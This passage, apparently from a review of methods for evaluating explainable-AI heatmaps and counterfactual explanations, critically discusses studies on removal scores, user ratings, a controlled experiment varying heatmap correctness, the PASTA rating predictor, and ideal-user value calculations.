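The deletion and insertion scores ranked the methods differently, which a count of wins doesn't show. Guided backpropagation came first on deletion but last on insertion. Grad-CAM came first on insertion, so a researcher who had used only that score would have chosen the method that helped people most.

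Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether people's estimates were better when the heatmaps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed a significant association, and in seven of these a better score went with worse estimates. Deletion was one of only two scores whose significant associations were all in the expected direction. These results are fragile because each score had only 12 values per method, one for each kind of object. Several of the associations could have arisen just because the network was unusually bad at recognising two or three of the objects.

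### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues studied explanations that list what changes would have reversed a prediction in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026). In their study, 167 people rated 85 such explanations for predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They answered five questions about each explanation, such as whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers and compared them with seven automatic scores, including the number of features changed and the similarity of the changed case to real ones.

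Across all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings. This score is high when the changed case lies much closer to real cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9 percent of their variation. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

The pattern also differed between topics, and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred few and small changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. These preferences may be backwards, because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers do not mention reversing it before the analysis. If they did not, a positive correlation means that explanations with higher scores got worse ratings. The finding that most correlations are weak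 holds either way.

Combining the scores did not solve the problem. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of prediction model. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained a third of the variation, and using more than three or four scores made the predictions worse. Even the one-third figure is doubtful, because it is the best of many attempts on only 25 explanations.

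Noise in the ratings may partly explain this result, since individual participants agreed little with each other and no score can predict random differences of opinion. A score that fails to predict approval could also measure faithfulness well.

### Why comparing whole methods can mislead

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that methods differ in appearance as well as faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces a smooth coloured patch, guided backpropagation picks out edges, and LIME marks off whole sections of the image. If people do better with Grad-CAM, its heatmaps may be more faithful or just easier to read.

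Differences in how heatmaps look can hide a real benefit of faithfulness. Suppose that every 10 points of correctness raise people's accuracy by 4 points, and that a speckled heatmap lowers it by 10 points compared with a smooth one. Method A is 90 percent correct and speckled, and method B is 80 percent correct and smooth. People's accuracy will be 6 points higher with B. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that less correct explanations are more useful, although making either method more correct would help its users.

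Another difficulty is that the methods in these studies often had similar scores. Even if faithfulness matters, a small difference in it may have too little effect on people for an experiment to detect.

### An experiment that changed only correctness

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by making their own explanations and setting how correct they were. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes, A or B, an AI would assign to each line. Each line was a random walk of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 30 of them. The random walk had similar peaks and valleys, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, not which class the line belonged to.

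The "AI" was the rule about peaks and valleys, not a trained model, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation was. To make a heatmap less correct, they moved the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the true one, keeping the colours and smoothness the same. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness, practised on 20 lines with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

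| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Mean prediction accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest loss of accuracy that matters was 10 points, or two more errors in 20 predictions. In the step from 100 to 85 percent, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the result was inconclusive because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. In the step from 85 to 70 percent, accuracy fell by 8.1 points, which was statistically significant. In the step from 70 to 55 percent, it fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points.

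Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent correctness, below which further errors make little difference. The flat last step is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people with 70 percent correct heatmaps already scored 54.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Losing another 10 points would have put them well below chance, so a steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would look much the same.

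A small error made the heatmaps nearly useless. At 70 percent correctness, the highlighted region was off by 9 points on the 200-point line and still covered the middle of the true region, yet nobody in that group correctly predicted more than 75 percent of the answers.

Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the answers, while many others stayed close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 named the right pattern. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named it, nine named a wrong one, and two named none. Some of those 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, and others may have found a way to use the heatmap without understanding the AI's rule.

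Participants also rated the explanations. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. In the group with 55 percent correct heatmaps, 37 percent of people said they understood how the AI worked, though the group as a whole did little better than guessing. A questionnaire would therefore have been least informative about the flawed heatmaps, which most need checking.

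This study gives better evidence than the earlier ones that faithfulness matters to users, because its heatmaps differed only in how correct they were. It does not validate removal scores, because Baer and colleagues measured correctness as overlap with a region they had planted, whereas a removal score is an estimate of correctness that may be wrong. Every group saw a heatmap, so we cannot tell whether the less correct ones misled people or just failed to help. The results may not apply to real models, which usually follow more complicated rules, or to real attribution methods, whose errors can be more varied than a sideways shift.

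### A program that predicts people's preferences

Some researchers want automatic scores that reproduce human judgement. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers from 24 people. The explanations came from 20 methods and covered 1,000 images. They then trained a program, PASTA, to predict how people would rate a new explanation. An existing vision-language model converts the image and its heatmap into a list of numbers, and a small network turns these into a rating from 1 to 5.

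One question asked annotators whether the explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class. On this question, the best version of PASTA had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84, although this is probably inflated because the annotator's own vote helped determine the most common rating. On whether an explanation was easy to understand, the correlations were 0.25 for PASTA and 0.72 for a single annotator.

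PASTA makes such plausibility ratings easy to produce and repeat, but it does not remove belief bias from them. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the program may inherit its annotators' biases.

They also showed what can happen when a method uses PASTA as its target. RISE is a method that covers random parts of an image and gives each mask a weight according to the network's score for the class. The researchers changed the weight to

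$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating, $S_{\text{class}}$ is the network's score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a picture labelled "home or hotel", raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. For a picture labelled "Renaissance", the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed. With $\lambda$ at 1, the heatmaps began to mark irrelevant areas and omit relevant ones. Two pictures prove little, but the first is an example of what Herman warned about, a method that gains approval by becoming less accurate.

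PASTA can also be used to select explanations after running many methods on an image, by keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. Explanations selected this way had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that PASTA can make explanations easier to interpret without making them less faithful. But both values are close to zero, and a fairer comparison would be with the most faithful method rather than the average across methods.

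Preferences can also be a poor guide to performance. In a comparison of three methods in the 2024 version of the paper, PASTA rated guided backpropagation only 1.85, while Grad-CAM and RISE got more than 3.1. Yet guided backpropagation helped Biessmann and Refiano's participants most. The images and tasks were different, but a researcher who used PASTA to choose a method for that experiment would probably have rejected the best one.

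### The most that an ideal user could gain

Guo and colleagues use computation for a different purpose, to find out how much room for improvement a decision leaves before anyone tests an explanation on people. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome and always takes the best action. If $V$ is the information the user sees, $s$ the true state of the world, $a$ the action and $u$ the payoff, the ideal user's average payoff is

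$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy earns 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy earns a fixed amount, here 0.5. The ideal doctor therefore does a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above one half. Here are 100 invented patients:

| What the scan shows | Patients | With the disease | Best action | Points |
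|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow with a jagged edge | 30 | 27 | Biopsy | 27 |
| Shadow with a smooth edge | 30 | 9 | No biopsy | 15 |
| No shadow | 40 | 4 | No biopsy | 20 |

With the scans, the ideal doctor earns 62 points, or 0.62 per patient. Without information about individual patients, the doctor can order a biopsy for everyone, which earns 40 points, or for nobody, which earns 50. The scans are therefore worth at most 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 per patient.

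Suppose a heatmap highlights the shadow whenever there is one, whatever its edge looks like. An ideal doctor who saw only the heatmap would biopsy the 60 patients with a shadow, 36 of whom have the disease, and earn 36 + 20 = 56 points. The heatmap alone is worth 0.06, half of the possible gain. A heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the chest would be worth nothing.

Real doctors may already know what the heatmap shows. If they do a biopsy on everyone with a shadow, they score 0.56 points per patient without the heatmap, and their decisions already reflect the information it gives. They can gain the remaining 0.06 only by noticing the edge of the shadow. Suppose a trial finds that the heatmap makes doctors look more closely, so that they spare ten patients with smooth-edged shadows a biopsy, three of whom have the disease. The doctors now score 5 points on those ten patients instead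 of 3. The actual effect of the heatmap is 0.02 points per patient, a third of the remaining 0.06.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who already has the model's input and prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation contains no new information. Explanations can help only because real people overlook or misread some of that information.

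The maximum gain of 0.12 is therefore the same for every explanation, including a useless one, so it cannot be used to rank them. A small maximum gain can show that a decision is a poor test case, because nobody could improve on it much. Explanations can be ranked by the value each has on its own, which is 0.06 for the heatmap, but Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how useful they are in practice. In the example, the heatmap improved decisions by making doctors look at the scan again, which this value does not measure.

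The calculation is also harder with real scans, because no two are identical. An ideal user who had memorised every past scan would seem to make perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping similar scans and checking the result on new cases. The calculated maximum then depends on the grouping, and a doctor who notices a detail that the grouping ignores could exceed it.

They applied the method to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did poorly on their own, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, showing similar reviews by 8, and highlighting random words by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the differences may be due to chance. Random highlights give no guidance about which words matter, so much of LIME's benefit may have come from something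 else, such as more careful reading.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, but they did the calculation after the results were known. A forecast published before an experiment would be a harder test.
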